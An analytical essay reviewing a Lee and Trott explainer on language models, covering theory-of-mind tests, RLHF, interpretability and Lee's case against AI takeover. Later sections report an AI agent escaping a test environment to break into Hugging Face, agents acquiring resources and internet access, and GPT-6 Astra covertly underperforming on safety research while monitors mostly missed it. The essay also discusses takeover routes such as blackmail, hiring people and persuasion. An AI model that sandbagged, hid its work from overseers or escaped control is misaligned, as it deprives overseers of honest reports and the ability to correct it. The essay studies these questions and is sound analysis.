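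Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. This fits Trott's comparison of language models with Clever Hans. Kosinski did guard against plain memorisation by having a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write his tasks from scratch, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes. But a model can still learn the usual plot of a false-belief story and apply it to a new one.

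The failures may also have a narrower cause than a lack of theory of mind. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time. They concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model could lack that piece of common sense and still keep track of beliefs reasonably well.

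*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), a broader study, compared models with 1,907 people. It found GPT-4 at or above human level on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but poor at recognising social blunders. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could make the right inference about blunders but was too cautious to commit to an answer. Llama 2 beat people on blunders, apparently because it tended to assume that characters were ignorant. The raw scores therefore probably understated GPT-4's ability to recognise blunders and overstated Llama 2's.

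Later work has not settled the matter. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, suspected that developers had trained newer models on such tasks, given how suddenly the scores rose. They suggested tests with a radically different structure, since new names and objects would not be enough. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) asked models to use beliefs as well as report them, in a game where players had to persuade someone by working out what that person knew and wanted. People outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview, but the model did better than people when the game required little such inference.

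GPT-4's results under Kosinski's stricter scoring make it unlikely that the model succeeded by simply copying labels, but they don't rule out that it succeeded because it was trained on similar stories. Ullman tested GPT-3.5 and expected that newer systems would soon get his examples right, so his results are poor evidence about the models of 2026.

### Do language models understand language?

Lee and Trott mention the critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase that the linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper. They argued that a model strings words together according to how words combine in its training text, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. A year earlier, Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning links words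 to something outside language.

The usual reply is that text contains a lot of information about the world, and a model may need to represent some of it to predict text well. The two sides can agree about what a model did and still disagree about whether to call it understanding. In the explainer's comments, one reader wrote that GPT-4 had drawn a unicorn only by combining descriptions of unicorns with instructions for drawing. Another replied that the first reader had described understanding the task.

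Lee and Trott avoid the dispute. They say that if a model consistently answers a type of question correctly, and researchers have ruled out other explanations, the result is important whether or not the model understands as people do. This is a sensible way to judge what a model can do. But ruling out other explanations is difficult, and the precaution they mention, keeping the test questions out of the training data, would not have revealed the weaknesses Ullman found.

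Good performance also reveals little about how a model gets its answers. Lee and Trott write that GPT-2 worked out that John giving a drink to John "doesn't make sense". But the heads they describe detect a repeated name, and an irrelevant sentence about Mary made the model choose John much more often. Ullman argues that it's reasonable to accept a test for children and doubt it for a machine, because what we know about how a mind works affects what we should conclude from its answers.

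### Training beyond next-word prediction

In 2022, ChatGPT's training already included a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the explainer mentions only in a footnote. In this stage, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each answer. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, a standard formula puts the chance that people prefer it at 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 percent. The developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

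More recently, companies have added reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems and code. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and gets three right. If each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong answer gets 0, the average is 0.3. One common method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward. It then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely, in proportion to 0.7, and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to 0.3. No human has to write out a solution for the model to copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025.

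Lee covered the change in a 2025 sequel, *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, which Ars also ran. He begins with BabyAGI and AutoGPT, programs from 2023 that repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to carry out long tasks and usually went off track. Lee blames this on learning by imitation. A model that has seen mostly good work gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and each mistake puts it in a less familiar situation, where it is likely to make another. If it has a 1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise in the situations its own actions lead to.

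None of this changes the mechanics the explainer describes. A tuned model still uses attention and feed-forward layers and gives every possible next token a probability. But Lee and Trott's explanation of why next-word prediction works so well now accounts for only part of what models can do. The newer training also weakens the suggestion they quote from Kosinski, that theory of mind emerged as a by-product of language ability, because people's feedback helped shape the later models he tested.

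### "Years—perhaps decades"

Lee and Trott predicted that understanding the inner workings of LLMs would take "years—perhaps decades". The best-known progress since then is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025. Anthropic's researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, by training a more readable network to imitate its feed-forward layers. The new network's units, called features, often correspond to a recognisable idea, while an ordinary neuron may respond to many unrelated ones. The researchers then traced how features influenced one another on a particular prompt.

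In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This goes beyond the Brown study of Poland and Warsaw, because the model had to work out an intermediate fact that wasn't in the prompt. The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was not relying on the two-step reasoning alone.

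Lee and Trott had thought that explaining the prediction of a single word could take months or years. On this point the explainer was too pessimistic, because Anthropic's researchers could produce a partial explanation for a short prompt in a few hours. But they got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their method also didn't explain why attention heads moved information from one word rather than another, the part Wang and colleagues had studied most closely in GPT-2. More than three years after the explainer, its forecast of "years" has proved right, and a complete account of even a small model still seems a long way off.

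## Why does Lee doubt that AI will take over the world?

The explainer takes no position on AI takeover. Lee has argued against the idea without Trott, first in a 2014 Vox article and again in two newsletter posts in 2023. His September 2025 book review in Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, is the most useful place to start because it shows how much of the case for worry he accepts.

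*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Lee divides its argument into three steps: people are on a path to building AI with superhuman intelligence, those systems will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to ensure they use this power for good.

Lee rejects the second step, from intelligence to overwhelming power, but he mostly accepts the first and agrees with much of the third. He doesn't know when AI will surpass people, but he expects fast enough progress over the next decade that the question deserves attention now, and he thinks sceptics who consider it remote are too complacent. On the third step, Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow AI models instead of crafting them, since training produces a working system that nobody understands. They conclude that people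 can't design models to follow instructions or human values predictably, and Lee agrees. His position is unusual because many people in the industry accept the first two steps and hope that alignment will succeed.

### Factories, permits and hired hands

Lee's oldest argument is that machines depend on people. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises the Vox version. Computers need people to repair them and to supply energy and raw materials. Robots could do this work in principle, but robots able to maintain all the world's machines would be extremely complex and would need more robots to maintain them. Living things avoid this problem because they grow from cells, which copy themselves.

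In 2023 Lee wrote that "you can't control the world without manpower, infrastructure, natural resources", and that a rogue AI would start with none of these. Few if any robots could fix an overhead power line or replace a failing server.

The obvious objection is that an AI could pay people. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already made this argument. A reader of Lee's post argued that he could earn money from remote work and use it to hire people in cities he would never visit, and that an AI could do the same. There would be strong economic pressure against banning AI systems from spending money, and an AI that hacked someone's email could use blackmail instead.

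Lee replied in the comments on Understanding AI that he knew Karnofsky's essay and had left it out for lack of space. For the sake of argument, he assumed the AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers, then asked how it would build an army. He argued that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise that they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. A factory on a deserted Pacific island would first need a port and an airport, and the Americans would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but a global war takes heavier equipment. He admitted that a superintelligent AI might think of something he couldn't.

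This is a good answer to the idea of a robot army built from nothing, but a weaker one to an AI that takes over systems people already obey. Another reader pointed out that Amazon warehouse workers follow a computer's packing instructions, so a rogue AI could ship goods wherever it liked. Someone replied that such examples were interesting, but that they had trouble seeing how anyone gets from there to ruling the world.

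Lee often asks for this kind of detail. *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry* (Lee, 2024) argues in its subtitle that a productive safety debate "needs to get specific". Specific scenarios are easier to check, but finding flaws in one plan, or even ten, doesn't rule out that a smarter planner could come up with a better one.

He also uses history to show that brilliant people don't automatically end up in charge. Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing made discoveries that helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman kept control because only governments could mobilise the resources to enrich uranium or intercept Nazi messages. However, these scientists wanted the Allies to win, so we can learn little from their example about what a hostile group of much greater ability might do.

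Events in 2026 have weakened the premise that an AI would start with nothing. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes how an agent powered by OpenAI models escaped a test environment while working on a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, add that groups of agents worked together that summer to acquire resources and internet access. Computing resources are easier to steal than factories, though. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as the OpenAI-powered agent did, and a "rogue AI", which has left its servers and is acting to evade human control.

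### Rockets, proteins and peacocks

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to "crack the secrets of DNA" in less than a week, after which it could design living things for its own purposes. They describe trees as self-replicating factories that turn air into wood, and think an AI that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build factories of its own.

Lee answers with their own account of evolution. They say nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail, because evolution is too complex. They argue that people can't predict what AI training will produce either. Lee says an AI would have the same difficulty designing new forms of life, so it would have to test its designs in the real world, which is slow and error-prone. He thinks wars, elections and cultural change are also too complex for any intelligence to predict or control reliably.

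Lee made a version of this argument in his 2014 article, writing that someone locked in a room with books about Chinese would never become fluent without talking to Chinese speakers. He chose a poor example, since LLMs have since become fluent in Chinese mostly by processing text. His broader claim, that most of the information needed to solve hard problems isn't written down, has held up better. In late 2023 he wrote that much valuable knowledge was "locked up in the brains and private databases" of people and organisations.

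Readers of that post objected that an AI could run millions of copies of itself around the clock and could replace experiments with simulations. Lee replied in the comments on Understanding AI that a million AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people could design a rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A simulation has to leave things out, and only a physical test can show whether it left out something important. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specifications.

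His critic pointed out that engineers design skyscrapers using models based on past experience, not by watching a series of prototypes collapse, and that an AI could use the same data. The AI could still run tests, as long as it needed few enough and ran them quickly enough to stay ahead of people. Lee shows that experiments would slow an AI down, but people have to do experiments too, so his argument doesn't settle who would be faster.

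Biology provides a recent test. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done by specialised biology models. In the lab, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* that about 11 percent of the designs bound.

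Lee could say that nobody knew which 11 percent of the designs would work until a laboratory tested them. But laboratories can test many designs at once. If each design has an independent 11 percent chance of working, a batch of 20 will include at least one success about 90 percent of the time (1 − 0.89²⁰). Parallel testing therefore makes up for many bad predictions, at least when each test is cheap. Designing a protein that sticks to its target is still far short of designing a new organism, and each trial takes longer when researchers have to grow something.

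Lee also told a reader in 2023 that in most domains, text written by AI could only summarise knowledge already in the training data, and that new knowledge required interaction with the external world. This claim has held up only in part. Reinforcement learning has since offered a way round the limit in maths and code, where a program can check the answers, but no program can check a new life form in the same way.

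Several readers of the 2025 review thought Lee had set too high a standard by asking whether AI could predict complex systems perfectly. In the comments on Understanding AI, one pointed out that an unstable system can be easier to control than to predict. Fusion reactors contain plasma that would otherwise disperse within milliseconds, using control systems that rely on speed rather than intelligence. Another wrote that an AI with imperfect foresight would only need to be much better than humans. These objections refute the strongest form of Lee's claim. But a reactor's control system needs sensors and magnets already in place, so an AI trying to steer an economy or a war this way would also need access to the right equipment.

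### Can an AI win people over?

Lee has long thought that power depends more on relationships than on intelligence. He illustrated this in 2014 with a picture of the five most recent American presidents, and observed that scientists, philosophers and chess prodigies don't run societies. A plan to take over the world would need thousands of people to cooperate, and he saw no reason why a computer would be better at recruiting them than a human scientist would be.

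A reply that Lee almost certainly wrote under the late 2023 post says that people who expect AI to have a persuasion superpower misunderstand how persuasion works. People listen most to those they trust, and talking face to face works better than a phone call, which works better than text. An AI would start with no friends and couldn't meet anyone in person, so it would be at "a huge disadvantage".

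That now looks wrong as a general claim. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An AI also doesn't have to earn trust from scratch if it can imitate someone who already has it. Lee demonstrated this himself in a spring 2023 post on Understanding AI titled "I cloned my voice with AI and my mother couldn't tell the difference".

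Secret persuasion seems much harder than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

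A hostile AI would probably want to hide what it was doing, so the weak result for covert persuasion gives Lee some support. But the AI could argue openly for something that sounded harmless, such as a donation or a job. Neither study tested whether people would knowingly help an AI against other people, and Lee may well be right that few would. The danger is that the AI could get useful help from people who didn't know what they were helping with.

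### Chess and the second-best AI

Lee thinks chess is a misleading example of what greater intelligence can do. Yudkowsky and Soares use it repeatedly, and it often comes up in this debate because computers beat the best human players decades ago and the gap kept growing. But in chess, both players can see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead, and the two sides start with equal forces. Lee argues that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies.

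In 2023, a reader objected to an earlier version of this argument. The reader wrote that even chess programs can't search every line of play and have to rely on rough judgements, such as counting a rook as five points. AlphaZero learned its own judgements by playing against itself. AlphaStar, another AI system, beat almost all human players at StarCraft, a war game in which each side's forces are partly hidden from the other. So hidden information and a vast number of possible moves aren't enough on their own to protect people. But these systems could practise the actual game over and over, which nobody can do with a coup. Lee's point about unequal resources is stronger, though a more skilled player can overcome a bigger handicap.

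Lee adds that a person playing a chess computer can avoid humiliation by running a copy of the same program and playing the moves it recommends, which gives about an even chance of winning. He thinks people could use AI in the same way to resist a takeover. He argues that the first superhuman AI will probably be only slightly cleverer than the cleverest people, and that rival companies will have something similar within months. A takeover would therefore depend on whether the best AI can become dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI".

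The state of the industry in November 2026 partly supports Lee's view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, notes that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another. But this comparison covers only released models, and a few months can matter a great deal when progress is fast. The *Superintelligence FAQ* points out that as late as September 2015 no computer had beaten a professional at the board game Go in a fair match. By March 2016 a program had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1, and a rival program six months behind could not have competed with it.

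Progress may also be speeding up. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the increase. At that pace, a company three months behind is missing progress that used to take six months.

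Whether this turns into a fast takeoff depends partly on how long each round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite period unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the last. The total, 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds two years, however many rounds there are. But if every round takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but the result supports Lee's view that steps which can't be hurried, such as experiments or long training runs, limit how abruptly one AI can pull ahead.

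Even if rivals keep up, their models have to be willing and able to help. Lee expects that people will still be able to copy leading models and give the copies different goals, through prompts or further training. This is hard to reconcile with his agreement that nobody can make models follow human values predictably. If one model can't be trusted for that reason, another may not be either. One of his readers gave a partial answer, arguing that a model that misbehaves risks being replaced by a competitor, and that other models can help people catch it.

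In November 2026 OpenAI described a failure of roughly this kind in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16 percent on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. It didn't disclose that it was doing worse work. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. This doesn't suggest that AIs would side with one another against people. But someone relying on a second AI for defence needs to know when it is holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

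The attack on Hugging Face tested Lee's idea. The company did get help from other AI models, as he would have predicted, but it had to use Chinese ones. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, it couldn't use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic because the Trump administration had made limits on their cybersecurity abilities a condition of release. Restrictions meant to keep attackers from using AI can therefore also prevent companies from using it to defend themselves.

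Many competing AIs wouldn't necessarily leave people in charge, either. In late 2023 Lee predicted "a pluralistic and competitive economy" instead of a single AI that ruled the world, but the standard argument doesn't require a single AI. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes it as the claim that "a set of" badly motivated superhuman systems could take control of the future from humans. Competition between them would make that harder if at least some were reliably on our side.

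### Keeping AI away from weapons

In 2023, Lee proposed keeping AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure, rather than trying to prevent the creation of hostile AI. He called the arguments over alignment and fast takeoffs misguided. When a reader described a science-fiction story in which AIs gradually take over weapons, communications and companies while people fight among themselves, Lee replied that he and the reader were "saying the same thing". He found it totally plausible that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them.

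Lee concedes more here than his headlines suggest, because his confidence depends on people choosing to keep control. He acknowledged that they might lack the foresight and discipline to do so. One reader thought the policy would be more expensive than alignment, because it would give up much of what AI and robots could add to the physical economy. Another argued that people could pursue both, and would want to practise controlling simple systems before they had to control dangerous ones.

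Enforcement is a further problem. One reader suggested banning robots dexterous enough to maintain other machines, so that computers would always need people. Another thought requiring a human operator on site, who might supervise up to ten robots, would be enough. The first replied that such a rule would have to hold worldwide, despite strong incentives to cheat, and that inspectors could more easily see whether a robot had capable hands than whether it had a wireless connection.

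The permit offices and suspicious workers in Lee's argument would also offer little protection if people handed over control willingly. A reader of the 2025 review described how this might happen without a secret plot. Businesses and governments would keep giving AI more to do because it did the work well. By the time they discovered a serious problem, they might depend on it so heavily that switching it off would cause enormous damage.
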